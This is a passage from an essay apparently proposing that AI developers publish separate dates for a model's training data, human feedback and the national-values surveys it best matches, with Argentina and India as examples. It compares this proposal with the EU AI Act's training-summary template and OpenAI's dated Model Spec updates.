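| National values, by country | Argentina: 2017; India: 2012 | Comparison with every available survey | After a new survey or a change to the model |

If the developer gave only the training cutoff, users would see "June 2026", which is correct for the newest text. But a user who asked about attitudes in India would get a description that best fits 2012. The effective cutoff is a separate entry because, as Cheng and colleagues found, a model can fit a version of a source that is years older than the model's newest training text.

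Feedback needs its own date because it can change a model's advice without changing much of what the model knows. This date is the hardest entry to check from outside. A rater in 2026 may be judging answers about events in 2015, so the years mentioned in the examples don't show when the feedback was given. The developer's records are therefore the best evidence.

The entry should also include the date of the instructions that raters followed. A rater who follows 2023 instructions in 2026 is partly passing on the developer's 2023 values. If another AI model gave the feedback, the stamp should name that model and link to its stamp, because its values also come from particular times.

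The survey entry records which survey the model most resembles, and a model may fit India's 2012 survey best without having learned from it. The developer should allow for bias and random error before naming a year, because either can make an older survey look closest. If two surveys fit about equally well, the entry should list both. For many countries, the entry may have to be "undetermined".

### One survey wave, two dates

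Wave 7 of the World Values Survey spans several years, though a reader could easily take the label for a single date. Daryani and colleagues list the most common interview year for each country and wave. The years for Argentina and India are as follows.

| Country | Wave 4 | Wave 5 | Wave 6 | Wave 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 1999 | 2006 | 2013 | 2017 |
| India | 2001 | 2006 | 2012 | 2023 |

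Suppose a developer says that a model's national values match Wave 7. For Argentina that means 2017, before the pandemic, and for India it means 2023. By December 2026 the Argentine answers are nine years old and the Indian ones three. Averaging the two years would make the date stamp worse, because it would give 2020, when neither country was surveyed.

"One wave out of date" is just as unclear, because a model that fits Wave 6 best is four years behind the latest survey in Argentina and eleven years behind in India. The stamp therefore needs a year for each country and the year of that country's latest survey, so that users can tell whether a newer survey was available for comparison.

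This entry can also change even if the model stays the same. If the model fits the next Argentine survey better than the 2017 one, the developer should correct the stamp.

### The dates that developers and the EU publish now

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. They must use a template from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). It asks for these dates:

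- the day of the summary's last update
- the date when the model went on the EU market
- the month in which the developer last collected training data, and whether training on new data continues after that
- the first and last months in which the developer's own crawlers collected web pages.

Under the template, developers should give a name and a link for each large public dataset. If there is no link, they should describe the dataset and include the approximate start and end dates of collection, if they know them.

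The two training-data dates record when the data was collected, so a reader can't tell from them how old the text is. The template also covers every stage of training, so the latest month might be when a batch of human feedback was collected, even if the newest web text is older. For GPT-6 Astra, the latest month under the template is August 2026, when OpenAI last collected training data, rather than the April knowledge cutoff.

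Developers describe human feedback in a section for other sources, but they don't have to date it. Feedback from AI models goes under synthetic data, where developers have to name any general-purpose model they used that is on the market and link to its summary if one is available, so a reader can at least trace where the feedback came from. Developers don't have to give an effective cutoff, and a reader couldn't estimate one from the summary because they don't have to disclose the exact mix of sources either.

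These omissions make sense because the template exists mainly to help copyright holders and others exercise their legal rights. The Commission also hopes it will help companies that build on a model judge how diverse the training data is, including in language and culture, but it doesn't ask what period those cultures come from.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer who trains a model on additional data that changes the summary must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce this requirement since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. Only new training data triggers an update, so a developer whose model stays the same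 has nothing to report when society changes.

Anthropic has gone further on knowledge by listing a reliable knowledge cutoff as well as a training data cutoff. For values, the closest existing practice is to publish a dated document describing how a company wants its models to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an update to the Model Spec on 18 August 2026, and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced another on 29 October. The October version has the date in its web address, so anyone can cite that exact text. OpenAI has said it plans to publish new versions regularly in a public repository, and it has released some of the prompts it uses to test whether models follow the document.

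However, a developer's guidelines can be newer than the behaviour of its models. *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技, reports that OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the October version. Labelling those models' values "October 2026" would therefore date the company's aims rather than the models' behaviour. A useful stamp would identify the version the developer used in training and include the results of testing the model against it.

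A new version doesn't always mean new values. The August update mainly clarified how models should deal with teenagers and with false premises, and removed guidance for older kinds of model. The October update reorganised the whole document around five values, but the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who compared the two texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), found the new one philosophically and practically similar to the old. It would be reasonable to rerun the tests of value defaults whenever a developer trains a model on a new version, and to report a change in values only if the answers change.

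Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that an October addition to the spec sets a new default on following relevant social norms. This makes the date of a model's social knowledge more important, because a model can follow a country's norms only as it understands them. A model whose picture of India best fits 2012 might comply with the default and still give a user in Delhi outdated advice.
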